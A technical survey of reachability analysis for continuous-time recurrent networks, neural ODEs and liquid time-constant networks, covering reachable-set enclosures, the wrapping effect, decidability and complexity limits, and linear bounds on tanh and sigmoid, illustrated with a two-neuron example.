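# Reachability analysis of continuous-time neural networks

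## Continuous-time neural networks and their reachable sets

A continuous-time neural network is a system of differential equations with a network's weights on the right-hand side. Its state consists of one number per neuron, and the equations determine how fast each number changes at every instant, whereas an ordinary feed-forward network turns an input into an output through a fixed number of layers. Reachability analysis computes all the states that such a system can reach from a set of starting states, while a simulation follows only one starting state. The result can be used to prove, for example, that a network controlling a machine never brings it into a dangerous condition, or that slight changes to an image do not affect its classification.

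Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, trace reachability analysis to the automatic checking of discrete systems, such as computer hardware, in the 1980s. Researchers extended it to continuous systems in the 1990s, and the first tools that could handle nontrivial continuous dynamics appeared in the early 2000s. Musau and Johnson (2018), in *Verification of Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks (Benchmark Proposal)*, still knew of no verification method for recurrent networks.

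### The equations

The standard model is the continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN. With n neurons it reads

uᵢ′ = −uᵢ/τᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(uⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ(t),  i = 1, …, n.

Here uᵢ is the state of neuron i and uᵢ′ its rate of change. The first term is the decay term. If it were alone, the state would sink towards zero and lose a factor of e in every τᵢ units of time, which is why τᵢ has the name "time constant". The weight wᵢⱼ gives the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, the bias θⱼ shifts the level at which neuron j responds, and Iᵢ(t) is an input from outside. (Musau and Johnson print the bias with the index i in their scalar equation, but their matrix version agrees with the form above.) The activation function f is nearly always one of two S-shaped curves, the logistic sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent:

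σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),  tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x))/(e^x + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid takes values between 0 and 1, and tanh between −1 and 1. Tanh is a rescaled and shifted sigmoid, since tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. Both are almost straight near zero and flatten out on either side.

Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, cite a theorem of Funahashi and Nakamura that a sufficiently large CTRNN can approximate the finite-time trajectories of any smooth dynamical system to any desired accuracy. They also cite Randall Beer's work on small networks, which showed that two neurons are enough to produce fixed points, limit cycles (closed loops that the state follows forever) and bistability, where the starting point determines which of two resting states the network ends in. Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural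 Networks*, calls the model "simple but dynamically-universal". This universality makes it unlikely that any verification method works well on every CTRNN, because such a method would also work well, up to a small approximation error, on every smooth dynamical system.

Two newer models appear alongside the CTRNN in the verification literature. The neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, comes from Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. They started from residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the state, hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + f(hₜ, θₜ), and asked what happens as the layers multiply and the corrections shrink. In the limit the correction becomes a rate of change, and the network that computes it may have several layers of its own. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural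 Ordinary Differential Equations*, write it as

z′ = h_m( … h₂(h₁(z)) … ),  with h_k(x) = σ_k(W_k x + b_k),

where σ_k is the activation function of layer k, W_k its weight matrix and b_k its bias vector. Compared with the CTRNN, activations now sit inside other activations, and there is no built-in decay.

The liquid time-constant network of Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, keeps the decay but makes its speed depend on the state and the input:

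x′ = −[1/τ + f(x, I, t, θ)] x + f(x, I, t, θ) A.

Here f is again a small network and A is a vector of parameters. Rearranging the terms gives x′ = −x/τ + f·(A − x), so the state decays towards zero while also moving towards A, with a strength f that varies over time. The effective time constant is τ/(1 + τf), which lies between τ/(1 + τ) and τ if f has a sigmoid output. The product of f and x matters for reachability because an enclosure of this network has to bound products of uncertain quantities as well as nonlinear activation functions.

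### Why trajectories exist and stay in a box

Reachability analysis assumes that each initial state has exactly one trajectory under a given input. Picard's existence theorem guarantees this if the right-hand side of the differential equation is continuous in time and Lipschitz in the state, meaning that the rates of change at two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Chen and colleagues point out that a neural ODE meets this condition when its weights are finite and its activation functions are Lipschitz, as tanh is. The CTRNN also meets it, because both S-curves have bounded slopes and the decay term is linear. Two trajectories under the same input therefore never reach the same state at the same time unless they are identical.

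A unique solution could still grow without limit. In a CTRNN the decay term prevents that, and a short calculation shows how large the state can get. Take f = tanh, and suppose that the input to neuron i never exceeds Īᵢ in absolute value. Since |tanh| is always below 1, everything in the equation apart from the decay term adds up to at most

Sᵢ = Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ| + Īᵢ

in absolute value. Hence uᵢ′ ≤ −uᵢ/τᵢ + Sᵢ, and the right-hand side is negative as soon as uᵢ exceeds τᵢSᵢ. In the same way uᵢ′ is positive once uᵢ drops below −τᵢSᵢ. Now draw the box with half-widths Mᵢ = τᵢSᵢ. On every face the motion points inwards or at worst runs along the face, so a trajectory that starts in the box never gets out. For a neuron that starts outside, the inequality integrates to

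|uᵢ(t)| ≤ Mᵢ + (|uᵢ(0)| − Mᵢ) e^(−t/τᵢ),

and the excess over Mᵢ dies away at least as fast as the decay term alone would make it. Because tanh never quite attains 1, a neuron with at least one nonzero incoming weight even gets inside its bounds after a finite time. With the sigmoid the box is lopsided. Its lower edge is τᵢ times the sum of the negative weights plus the smallest input, and its upper edge is τᵢ times the sum of the positive weights plus the largest input.

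Hasani and colleagues prove a similar bound for liquid networks, which can be seen from the second form of the equation. If a component of x lies above both 0 and the corresponding entry of A, then −x/τ and f·(A − x) both push it down; if it lies below both, they push it up. A state that starts between the two therefore stays between them. The argument needs f ≥ 0, which a sigmoid guarantees and tanh does not. The bound also ensures that solutions exist for all time, which is not automatic because the product of f and x is in general Lipschitz only on bounded regions. The neural ODE architecture guarantees no such bound. A tanh last layer limits how fast the state moves, but the state can still drift in one direction indefinitely.

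The box holds for all time and takes one addition per weight to compute. It is often far too big, because it depends only on the size of the weights, the inputs and the time constants. A tighter enclosure has to track how the state changes over time. In one of Musau and Johnson's two benchmark networks, where the time constant is 10⁶, the first neuron's bound is about 2.2 million for trajectories that start within 1 of the origin.

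### Reachable sets

Write X₀ for the set of allowed starting states and ξ(t; x₀, I) for the state at time t of the trajectory that starts at x₀ and receives the input I. The reachable set at time t is

R(t) = { ξ(t; x₀, I) : x₀ in X₀, I(s) an allowed input for every s from 0 to t }.

The reachtube over the interval from 0 to T, written R([0,T]), is the union of the sets R(t) for all t in that interval. Whether one needs the whole reachtube or only the final set R(T) depends on how the network is used. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues distinguish neural ODEs that model a process over time from those that replace a stack of layers, for instance in an image classifier. The whole reachtube matters for those that model a process. For those that replace layers, training fixes the final time, usually at 1, and only the set at that time matters because nobody reads the earlier states.

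For a nonlinear network there is almost never a formula for R(t), and for broad classes of systems no algorithm can decide every reachability question, as the next section explains. The tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains R(t) and possibly more. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on discrete-time systems, describes the same approach. The exact next set is intractable in general, so the software uses a larger set that is easy to compute and guaranteed to contain every successor.

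A method is sound if the set it returns contains every state that the network can reach. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues require that, for every x in the input set, the network's output for x lies in the computed set. They call a method complete if the converse holds, meaning every point of the computed set is the output for some x. Over-approximation gives up completeness to keep soundness. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, so the difficulty lies in making the set tight. The entire state space is always a sound answer, and so is the box from the previous section whenever X₀ lies inside it.

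### The two-neuron example

One small network will serve as the test case for all the methods that follow:

u₁′ = −u₁ − 2 tanh(u₂)
u₂′ = −u₂ + 2 tanh(u₁)

The network is a CTRNN with both time constants equal to 1, no biases and no input. Neuron 2 inhibits neuron 1 with weight −2, and neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with weight 2. The starting set X₀ is the square |u₁| ≤ 0.1, |u₂| ≤ 0.1. Each neuron has a single incoming weight of size 2, so the box derived above has half-width 2, twenty times that of X₀.

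The Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the right-hand side with respect to the state, describes the motion near a given point. The slope of tanh at u is 1 − tanh²(u), so the rows of the Jacobian are

(−1, −2(1 − tanh²u₂)) and (2(1 − tanh²u₁), −1).

At the origin the slopes equal 1 and the rows become (−1, −2) and (2, −1). The eigenvalues solve (λ + 1)² + 4 = 0, which gives λ = −1 ± 2i, so trajectories spiral inward. Their distance from the origin shrinks like e^(−t) because the real part is −1. They turn anticlockwise at 2 radians per unit of time, the size of the imaginary part. A full turn takes π units of time and brings a trajectory about 23 times closer to the origin.

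The eigenvalues describe the flow only very close to the origin, but the true rates of shrinking and turning within the starting square differ from them by less than one per cent, because tanh is nearly linear there. This network is also simple enough to prove that every trajectory in the plane converges to the origin. The diagonal entries of the Jacobian are −1 everywhere and add up to −2, so the area of any patch of states shrinks as e^(−2t). This rules out closed loops, because the flow would carry the region inside a loop onto itself without changing its area. A resting state must satisfy u₁ = −2 tanh(2 tanh(u₁)), and the two sides have opposite signs unless u₁ = 0, so the origin is the only resting state. Since trajectories are also bounded, convergence follows from the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem.

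This gives reference values for checking the methods. The true reachable set at time t has area 0.04 e^(−2t). At t = 1 it is very nearly a square again, with half-side 0.037, turned by about 115 degrees, and the smallest upright box around it has half-width 0.049. However, the set does not shrink in every direction from the start. At the corner (0.1, −0.1) the first equation gives u₁′ = −0.1 + 2 tanh(0.1) ≈ +0.099, so trajectories near that corner first move out of the starting square. Over the whole reachtube, u₁ reaches a maximum of about 0.108 at around t = 0.16, after which the contraction reduces it.

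### Safety as an intersection test

Let U be a set of states that must never occur. The network is safe up to time T if its reachtube and U have no point in common. The exact reachtube is not available, but a sound enclosure of it can be enough to prove safety. If the enclosure does not intersect U, neither does the reachtube inside it, so the network is provably safe up to time T. If the enclosure overlaps U, the check is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the network never visits.

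In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan analyze a model of a patient with type-1 diabetes whose insulin pump is run by an automatic controller. They computed an enclosure of the possible blood glucose levels over 24 hours for each of two versions of the control algorithm. For one version, the enclosure stayed below 260 mg/dl, which proved that the model's glucose levels do too. For the other, the enclosure reached 260 mg/dl, and the analysis could not determine whether the glucose levels themselves could go that high.

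Robustness questions have the same form. To check whether an image classifier built on a neural ODE gives the same label to every slightly altered copy of an image, let X₀ contain all those copies and let U contain the final states that the last layer maps to any other label. The classifier is robust around that image if the reachable set at the final time does not intersect U. The calculation can also run backwards from U to find the states that can lead to it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, recommends the forward direction when there is a definite worst-case starting set, and the backward direction when the goal is to find which states are safe for a robot in general.

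Simulating the network from many starting points can find faults, but it cannot prove that there are none, because the untested starting points always outnumber the tested ones. Althoff and colleagues note that industry mostly relies on such simulation. In the two-neuron network, let the unsafe set U be the states with u₁ ≥ 0.105. The network is unsafe because u₁ reaches 0.108 in its reachtube. But the starting points that lead into U occupy less than 1/2,000 of the square, next to one corner, so a thousand random simulations would more likely than not miss all of them.

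Random simulation can miss much more in larger systems. Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a system with three state variables and four modes of operation from 5,000 random starting points, and only 6 of the trajectories reached one particular mode. They mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily.

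Simulation has a second gap, which more samples do not close. A numerical solver only approximates a trajectory, and its error tolerance, as Chen and colleagues describe it, controls the error only approximately, so it does not guarantee a bound. The error is usually harmless, but a proof has to account for it where the margin to U is small. Some sound methods do start from simulated trajectories, but they add a bound on how far neighbouring trajectories can diverge, and the hard part is computing that bound.

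### Shapes for sets, and the wrapping effect

A computer cannot store an arbitrary set, so each method uses a particular family of shapes. The simplest is the interval, a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, which in several dimensions gives a box with sides parallel to the axes. An ellipsoid is a stretched and tilted ball, the set of points x with (x − c)ᵀQ(x − c) ≤ 1 for a centre c and a positive definite matrix Q. A zonotope with centre c and generator vectors g₁, …, g_p is the set of all points c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p whose coefficients lie between −1 and 1. The starting square of the two-neuron example is a zonotope with centre 0 and generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1).

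Every step of a reachability calculation uses two operations. A linear map rotates, stretches or shears a set. The Minkowski sum adds every point of one set to every point of another, and is needed whenever an uncertain input or an error bound is added to the state. Althoff and colleagues tabulate which families of shapes are closed under each operation, meaning that the result belongs to the same family.

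| Shape in n dimensions | Numbers to store | Survives a linear map | Survives a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2n | no | yes |
| Ellipsoid | n(n + 3)/2 | yes | no |
| Zonotope with p generators | n(p + 1) | yes | yes |

When a method can't represent the result of a step exactly, it must enclose that result in a larger shape that it can represent, and the next step starts from the larger shape. The error that builds up is called the wrapping effect. Rump and Kashiwagi give the simplest case in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*. If a square with sides parallel to the axes is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is wider than the original square by a factor of √2, even though the square's size hasn't changed. They count the effect among the major obstacles to integrating differential equations over long times.

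The error compounds because the next turn acts on the box, not the square. After n turns of 45 degrees, the box is too wide by a factor of (√2)ⁿ, an example that also appears in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*. After eight turns, which make a full circle, the true square is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide.

Smaller steps make this widening worse, whereas in ordinary numerical integration they usually reduce the error. A turn by a small angle φ widens the box by a factor of cos φ + sin φ. One turn of 45 degrees therefore widens it by a factor of 1.41, and two turns of 22.5 degrees widen it by 1.71 in total. As the steps shrink towards zero, the factor for the same 45 degrees approaches e^(π/4), about 2.19. Over a full circle, the limit is e^(2π), about 535, compared with 16 for eight steps of 45 degrees.

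A zonotope can be rotated without loss by rotating its generators. But each step that adds an uncertain input or an error bound also adds generators, and eventually the method has to reduce their number by enclosing the zonotope in a simpler one. The wrapping effect then returns, though more slowly. For linear systems with constant coefficients, Althoff and colleagues avoid this by propagating the starting set and the effect of the inputs separately and adding them only at the end. This relies on superposition, the property that the response to a sum is the sum of the responses. Superposition fails with tanh on the right-hand side, so every method for these networks has to control wrapping in some other way. The two-neuron network will test how well each method does this, because its states rotate by one radian every half unit of time while the true set contracts.

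## What can be computed in principle

Unlike the wrapping effect, which weakens only particular methods, some limits apply to every method, whatever shapes it uses to represent sets. These limits depend on which problem is being solved: enclosing the reachable set over a fixed time as tightly as desired, deciding exactly whether any trajectory enters the unsafe set U before time T, or deciding whether any trajectory ever enters U.

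### Enclosures over a fixed time

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the right-hand side. Two trajectories that start a distance d apart are at most d·e^(LT) apart at time T. For a network without uncertain inputs, this bound gives an algorithm for enclosing R(T). The algorithm divides X₀ into small cells and numerically follows the trajectory from the centre of each cell. It then places a box around each endpoint, with a half-width equal to e^(LT) times that of the cell, plus a bound on the numerical error. The union of the boxes contains R(T), and shrinking the cells and the time steps makes it as tight as desired.

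The numerical error of Euler's method has a computable bound. The method moves the state along its current rate of change for a step of length h. Each step adds an error of at most Kh²/2, where K bounds the second derivative of the trajectory, and multiplies the earlier error by at most 1 + Lh, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the network's dynamics. The total error up to time T stays below (Kh/(2L))(e^(LT) − 1).

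The two-neuron network shows how wasteful this can be. If distance means the larger of the two coordinate differences, L is 3, because the absolute values in a row of the Jacobian add up to at most 1 + 2. The bound therefore allows distances to grow 20-fold by t = 1, while the true set has shrunk to a half-width of 0.049. Computing the reachable set with boxes of half-width 0.01 takes about 40,000 cells for T = 1 and about 10¹⁵ for T = 5, even though the entire reachable set at T = 5 lies within 0.001 of the origin. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and sampling methods have the same problem.

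A cleverer algorithm might do much better than Euler's method, but probably not on every Lipschitz equation. *Lipschitz Continuous Ordinary Differential Equations are Polynomial-Space Complete* (Kawamura, 2010) studies a single equation h′(t) = g(t, h(t)) with h(0) = 0 on the time interval from 0 to 1. The function g is Lipschitz in h, and m binary digits of g can be computed in time polynomial in m. Ker-I Ko had shown in 1983 that polynomial memory is enough to compute m digits of h. Euler's method may need exponentially many steps, but it stores only the current time and the current estimate of h. Kawamura proved that for some g the solution is PSPACE-complete, which means that computing it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with polynomial memory. Most complexity theorists expect such problems to need more than polynomial time, though nobody has proved it.

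Kawamura's proof encodes logical formulas with quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists") in the solution h. It divides the time interval into infinitely many pieces, one for each formula. At the midpoint of each piece, h is positive if the corresponding formula is true and zero if it is false, and h returns to zero over the second half. The Lipschitz condition allows each digit of h to influence only much lower digits at the next step, so the construction evaluates the formula one quantifier at a time and writes each result into lower digits than the one before.

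This result does not apply to tanh and sigmoid networks. Their right-hand sides are analytic, meaning they have a convergent power series around every point, and Kawamura's overview of known results lists polynomial time as sufficient for that case. The overview treats one state variable, but power series work in the same way with several. The rectified linear unit or ReLU, max(0, x), is Lipschitz but not analytic, because it has a kink at zero. "Polynomial" refers only to the number of digits, for one fixed equation over one fixed time, and does not describe how the running time grows with T or with the size of the network. The factor e^(LT) is a problem when a method has to cover a whole set of starting states, but for a single trajectory of the two-neuron network at T = 5, 22 extra binary digits make up for it.

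### Exact answers within a time limit

Let U be the set of states with u₁ ≥ c, and let m be the largest value of u₁ in the reachtube up to time T. If m is below c, a sufficiently tight enclosure proves it. If m is above c, a simulation with error bounds eventually finds a trajectory that enters U. But if m equals c, neither method ever gives an answer, because no finite number of digits can establish that two real numbers are equal.

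*Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every real number that can be computed to any desired precision, whether the number equals zero. The argument uses Turing machines, idealised computers with a finite program and an unlimited tape. For a given machine, let a be the number between 0 and 1 whose i-th binary digit is 1 if the machine has halted within i steps and 0 otherwise. Running the machine for n steps gives the first n digits of a. But a = 0 exactly when the machine never halts, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide this for every machine.

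A network with ordinary rational weights contains no such artificial constants, so its reachability problem might be decidable. Whether it is depends partly on number theory. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that exact reachability within a time limit is decidable for linear systems if Schanuel's conjecture holds, an unproved statement about algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. The situation is worse for tanh networks. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) note in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verifying them exactly involves constraints whose decidability rests on contested hypotheses, even for feed-forward networks, which contain no differential equation.

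### Turing machines inside networks and equations

The standard way to prove that reachability with no time limit is undecidable is to build a system that simulates a Turing machine and enters U exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm for reachability would then decide halting, which is impossible. The theorems differ in which systems they cover.

*On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proved that recurrent networks in discrete time can simulate a universal machine, one that can run any program. The networks have rational weights, all neurons update together, and the activation is the saturated-linear function, which clips its input to the range from 0 to 1. About 1,000 neurons are enough, and the simulation takes time proportional to the machine's running time. Later work extended universality to smooth sigmoids, still in discrete time.

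A single neuron can store a whole tape in its state. Each 0 on the tape becomes the digit 1, each 1 becomes the digit 3, and the digits form a fraction in base 4. The tape "10" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To read the first symbol, the network clips 4x − 2 to the range from 0 to 1, which here gives 1. To delete that symbol, it computes 4x − 3 = 1/4, which is the code for the remaining "0". A continuous function can read the first symbol because the code is at most 1/2 for tapes that begin with 0 and at least 3/4 for tapes that begin with 1.

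This requires perfect precision. Every deletion multiplies an error by 4, so 20 deletions magnify it about a trillion times. *A Continuous-Time Hopfield Net Simulation of Discrete Neural Networks* (Šíma and Orponen, 1999) cites a result that any amount of analog noise reduces these discrete-time networks to finite automata. These are machines with a fixed amount of memory, and halting is decidable for them.

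*Computability with Polynomial Differential Equations* (Graça, Campagnolo and Buescu, 2011) showed that polynomial differential equations can simulate universal Turing machines under bounded noise. *Analytic one-dimensional maps and two-dimensional ordinary differential equations…* (Graça and Zhong, 2021) restates in detail an earlier theorem by Graça, Campagnolo and Buescu. For every Turing machine, there is a system z′ = g(t, z) with six state variables, where g combines sums, products, sines, cosines and arctangents. Even if the starting state is off by up to 1/4 in each coordinate and a suitably bounded disturbance acts on g throughout, three of the six variables lie within 1/2 of the correct configuration during the first half of every unit of time.

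The six variables hold two copies of the configuration, each with one number for the machine's internal state and two for the halves of the tape. One copy moves to the next configuration while the other holds the current one, and then they swap roles. Errors don't build up because the tape codes are whole numbers, and the function x − 0.2 sin(2πx) moves a slightly wrong value closer to the nearest whole number, such as from 3.2 to about 3.01.

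But the whole numbers that encode the tape grow with it, so the state must be able to leave every bounded region. A CTRNN with bounded inputs cannot do that, since its decay term confines it to a box. Graça and Zhong also construct a smooth system that simulates any Turing machine on the surface of a sphere, which is bounded. For simulations that are both bounded and robust, however, the talk *Continuous robust simulation of Turing machines on low-dimensional dynamical systems* (2023) lists only negative results. Undecidability is therefore unlikely in a CTRNN subject to noise.

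*Continuous-Time Symmetric Hopfield Nets Are Computationally Universal* (Šíma and Orponen, 2003) proves the closest theorem to the CTRNN. Its networks obey y′ = −y + σ(Wy + b), where σ is the saturated-linear function and W is a symmetric weight matrix. Substituting u = Wy + b gives u′ = −u + Wσ(u) + b, the CTRNN equation with a constant input. Because W is symmetric, the network has an energy that decreases along every trajectory, so it always comes to rest. Even so, 18n + 7 of these neurons can reproduce any computation by n on-off neurons, as long as that computation eventually settles. Part of the network is a binary counter that drives the rest with up to 2ⁿ pulses before it stops.

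A family of continuous-time neural networks, with larger networks for longer inputs, can simulate any Turing machine that uses polynomial memory. Predicting where a network comes to rest can therefore be as hard as any problem in PSPACE, measured against the size of the network. This is weaker than undecidability. The lower bound depends on large weights. According to *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009), it drops to roughly the level of polynomial time if the weights grow only polynomially with the network.

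### Neural ODEs in five dimensions

Bournez and colleagues also prove hardness results for neural ODEs. They begin with a ReLU network that has at most four neurons per layer and repeatedly takes its own output as its next input. The problem is to decide whether any starting state in a given box reaches a target region within T rounds. How hard this is depends on how the problem states T.

| Time bound | Complexity | Meaning |
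|---|---|---|
| T in unary, as T strokes | NP-complete | as hard as any problem whose solutions one can check in polynomial time |
| T in binary digits | NEXP-complete | the same with exponential time for checking; provably beyond polynomial time |
| none | undecidable | no algorithm answers every case |

All three rows have the same dynamics. Writing down a million rounds takes a million strokes in unary but only 20 digits in binary, so a short problem can specify a very long run if the number of rounds is written in binary.

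The starting box caused a difficulty that earlier simulations had avoided, because almost no point in a box is a valid tape code, and an invalid starting point that reached the target would invalidate the proof. The fourth coordinate prevents this. It becomes positive as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit and never returns to zero, which keeps the trajectory out of the target.

To get from networks to differential equations, the construction replaces ReLU with leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. This requires a fifth dimension. Each layer then becomes one unit of time in an equation whose right-hand side is Lipschitz and piecewise affine and changes from one unit to the next. A splitting method, which applies the linear part and the activation in turn, reproduces the network exactly with steps of length 1. The theorem is about this discretised sequence.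 The paper notes that the continuous trajectory need not encode any configuration of the machine, and leaves open whether the flow of a Lipschitz piecewise-affine equation can simulate a Turing machine in any dimension.

With steps that long, the computed sequence can differ drastically from the true trajectory. For the two-neuron network, Euler's method, a simpler scheme, with h = 1 makes the decay term cancel the old state, which leaves the rule (u₁, u₂) → (−2 tanh u₂, 2 tanh u₁). From (0.1, 0), the computed state moves outwards and is more than 1.9 from the origin after seven steps, whereas the true trajectory is then within 0.0001 of the origin. A hardness proof for the computed sequence would therefore establish little about the flow.

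Bournez and colleagues prove that reachability with a tolerance is NP-complete for iterated tanh and sigmoid networks with up to six neurons per layer, when the time bound is given in unary. They leave open whether this extends to tanh and sigmoid neural ODEs, because their conversion to a differential equation relies on properties of leaky ReLU.

The paper also concludes that the slowdown of verifiers as integration time grows is "an intrinsic complexity-theoretic phenomenon and not a solver artifact". This is hard to derive from the theorem, which guarantees only that hard cases exist. The cases in the proof are networks built to run Turing machines, in which each shift of the tape multiplies differences by 4. Elsewhere the paper concedes that its worst-case analysis "does not by itself explain solver behavior on trained networks". The evidence it cites for the slowdown comes from work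 on verifiers for feed-forward networks.

The two-neuron network is a counterexample to the general lesson. Since tanh(x) differs from x by at most |x|³/3, the distance r from the origin satisfies r′ ≤ −r + r³/3, so every trajectory from the starting square moves steadily inwards. By t = 5 all of them are within 0.002 of the origin, and they stay there. For any U farther out than that, checking the first five units of time is enough to decide whether a trajectory ever reaches U. A method that re-encloses the set in upright boxes at very small steps would still fail. The method itself causes this failure, because wrapping widens the boxes about 535-fold per turn and the contraction offsets only a factor of 23.

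The theorem rules out a verifier that is sound, fast and always conclusive on the whole class (in the unary case, assuming P ≠ NP). Enclosure tools aren't guaranteed to be conclusive. When one fails on a particular small network, it makes more sense to first check whether nearby trajectories really spread apart, and whether other tools fail at the same point, than to appeal to complexity theory.

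### Answers up to a tolerance

The usual way around exact undecidability is to relax the question slightly. Gao and colleagues write it as a logical sentence, here "for some start in X₀ and some time up to T, u₁ ≥ c", and choose a tolerance δ > 0. The weakened sentence has u₁ ≥ c − δ instead. They prove that there is an algorithm that always stops with one of two correct answers:

- "False": no trajectory reaches u₁ ≥ c, so the network is safe up to time T.
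- "δ-true": some trajectory reaches u₁ ≥ c − δ.

If the largest value of u₁ lies between c − δ and c, both "false" and "δ-true" are correct, and the algorithm may return either. It therefore doesn't need to determine whether the largest u₁ equals c exactly. The algorithm computes the largest u₁ minus c with an error below δ/4. If the result is less than −δ/2, the true difference is negative and "false" is correct. Otherwise the true difference is above −3δ/4, and "δ-true" is correct.

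In the two-neuron network, u₁ peaks at about 0.108. With c = 0.11 and δ = 0.001, the algorithm must return "false", which proves the network safe. With δ = 0.01 it returns "δ-true", even though the network is safe. A "δ-true" result therefore doesn't prove the network unsafe, and the natural next step is to try a smaller δ. If the peak equals c exactly, the result stays "δ-true" however small δ becomes. It is not always possible to tell in advance whether a question is in the grey area, where it is false but becomes true when relaxed by δ. Gao and colleagues prove that this is undecidable whenever the exact question is undecidable.

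The theorem covers any computable functions, including solutions of Lipschitz differential equations, as long as all variables range over bounded intervals. For Lipschitz equations on bounded domains, the relaxed problem is PSPACE-complete, and the hardness follows from Kawamura's theorem. Gao and colleagues show that without the bounds, the question can remain undecidable even when a small perturbation would not change the answer, so the tolerance does not generally make questions without a time limit decidable.

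*Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) applies the idea to systems that combine differential equations with switches between modes. One such tool is dReach, which builds on Gao's solver dReal. As Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out, dReach relies on other reachability tools to approximate the solutions of the differential equations, so it still needs good enclosures. A tight enclosure can also give a δ-answer by itself. If every point in the enclosure is within δ of a state in the true reachtube, the system is safe when the enclosure does not intersect U, and some trajectory comes within δ of U when it does.

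## Enclosing the sigmoid and tanh functions

A CTRNN is linear apart from its activation functions, and the image of a zonotope under a linear map can be computed exactly. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from these functions. If a neuron's state lies between l and u, a reachability tool has to work out which values tanh or the sigmoid can take on that interval, and how those values depend on the state.

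### Range, slope and curvature

A tool may need to know the activation function's range (the set of values it takes), slope and curvature on the interval [l, u]. The slope enters the Jacobian, so it affects how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate. The curvature, or second derivative, limits how far the function departs from a straight line, which bounds the remainder when a tool linearises the network.

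The sigmoid and tanh both increase everywhere, so their exact ranges over an interval follow from its end points. For example, tanh maps [l, u] onto [tanh l, tanh u]. For some networks, an interval method needs only these end points. But the range alone doesn't capture how the output depends on the input. For u between −0.1 and 0.1, the ranges of u and tanh(u) only limit the size of u − tanh(u) to about 0.2, although it never exceeds 0.00034.

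The slopes follow from the fact that each function's derivative is a polynomial in the function itself:

σ′ = σ(1 − σ),  tanh′ = 1 − tanh².

The slope of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), which is largest at σ = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The slope of tanh is at most 1. Both maxima occur at an input of 0.

Differentiating again gives tanh″ = −2y(1 − y²) with y = tanh(u). *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) shows that this cubic in y has its extremes at y = ±1/√3. At these points, u ≈ ±0.658 and the curvature has size 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.770. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) does the same calculation for the sigmoid and finds a largest curvature of √3/18 = 1/(6√3) ≈ 0.096, at inputs of about ±1.317. The two results agree with the identity tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, which implies that tanh's largest slope is 4 times the sigmoid's and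 its largest curvature is 8 times the sigmoid's.

These bounds are worst cases over the whole real line, and a tool can get tighter ones by computing them only over the function's input interval. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) recommends this as a preprocessing step. On the starting square of the two-neuron network, the slopes of tanh lie between 0.990 and 1, and the curvature is at most 0.198, about a quarter of the global bound.

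The sigmoid and tanh functions saturate, meaning their curves flatten on either side, which makes them easier to enclose when the whole input interval lies in a flat part. For example, the slope of tanh is below 0.01 between 3 and 5, so the input interval [3, 5] becomes an output interval of width about 0.005. Saturation makes enclosure harder when the interval also contains the steep part. A non-constant polynomial cannot stay flat over an interval, so one that follows the steep middle tends to overshoot at the ends, and one that fits the ends is too shallow in the middle.

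One way round this is to fit parts of the curve separately and intersect the resulting regions. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) encloses the graph of tanh between −20 and 20 with several quadratic inequalities in the input and output. It generates candidate inequalities on four overlapping intervals in the left half, such as [−4, −1.5] and [−1.2, −0.5], verifies them over the whole range, and obtains the other inequalities by symmetry.

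### Chords and tangents

A pair of straight lines, one above the curve and one below, is the enclosure that takes the least computation while keeping the link between input and output. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) notes that several line segments on each side would also work, but calls one line per side the most efficient and most widely used choice.

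Both functions are convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. On an interval to the right of zero, the chord between the end points therefore lies below the curve and every tangent lies above it. To the left of zero, the chord lies above the curve and the tangents lie below. For tanh on [0.5, 1.5], the chord has slope 0.443, and the tangent at 0.965 is parallel to it and 0.078 higher. These two lines bound the output to within 0.078 for each input, whereas the range alone leaves an uncertainty of 0.443.

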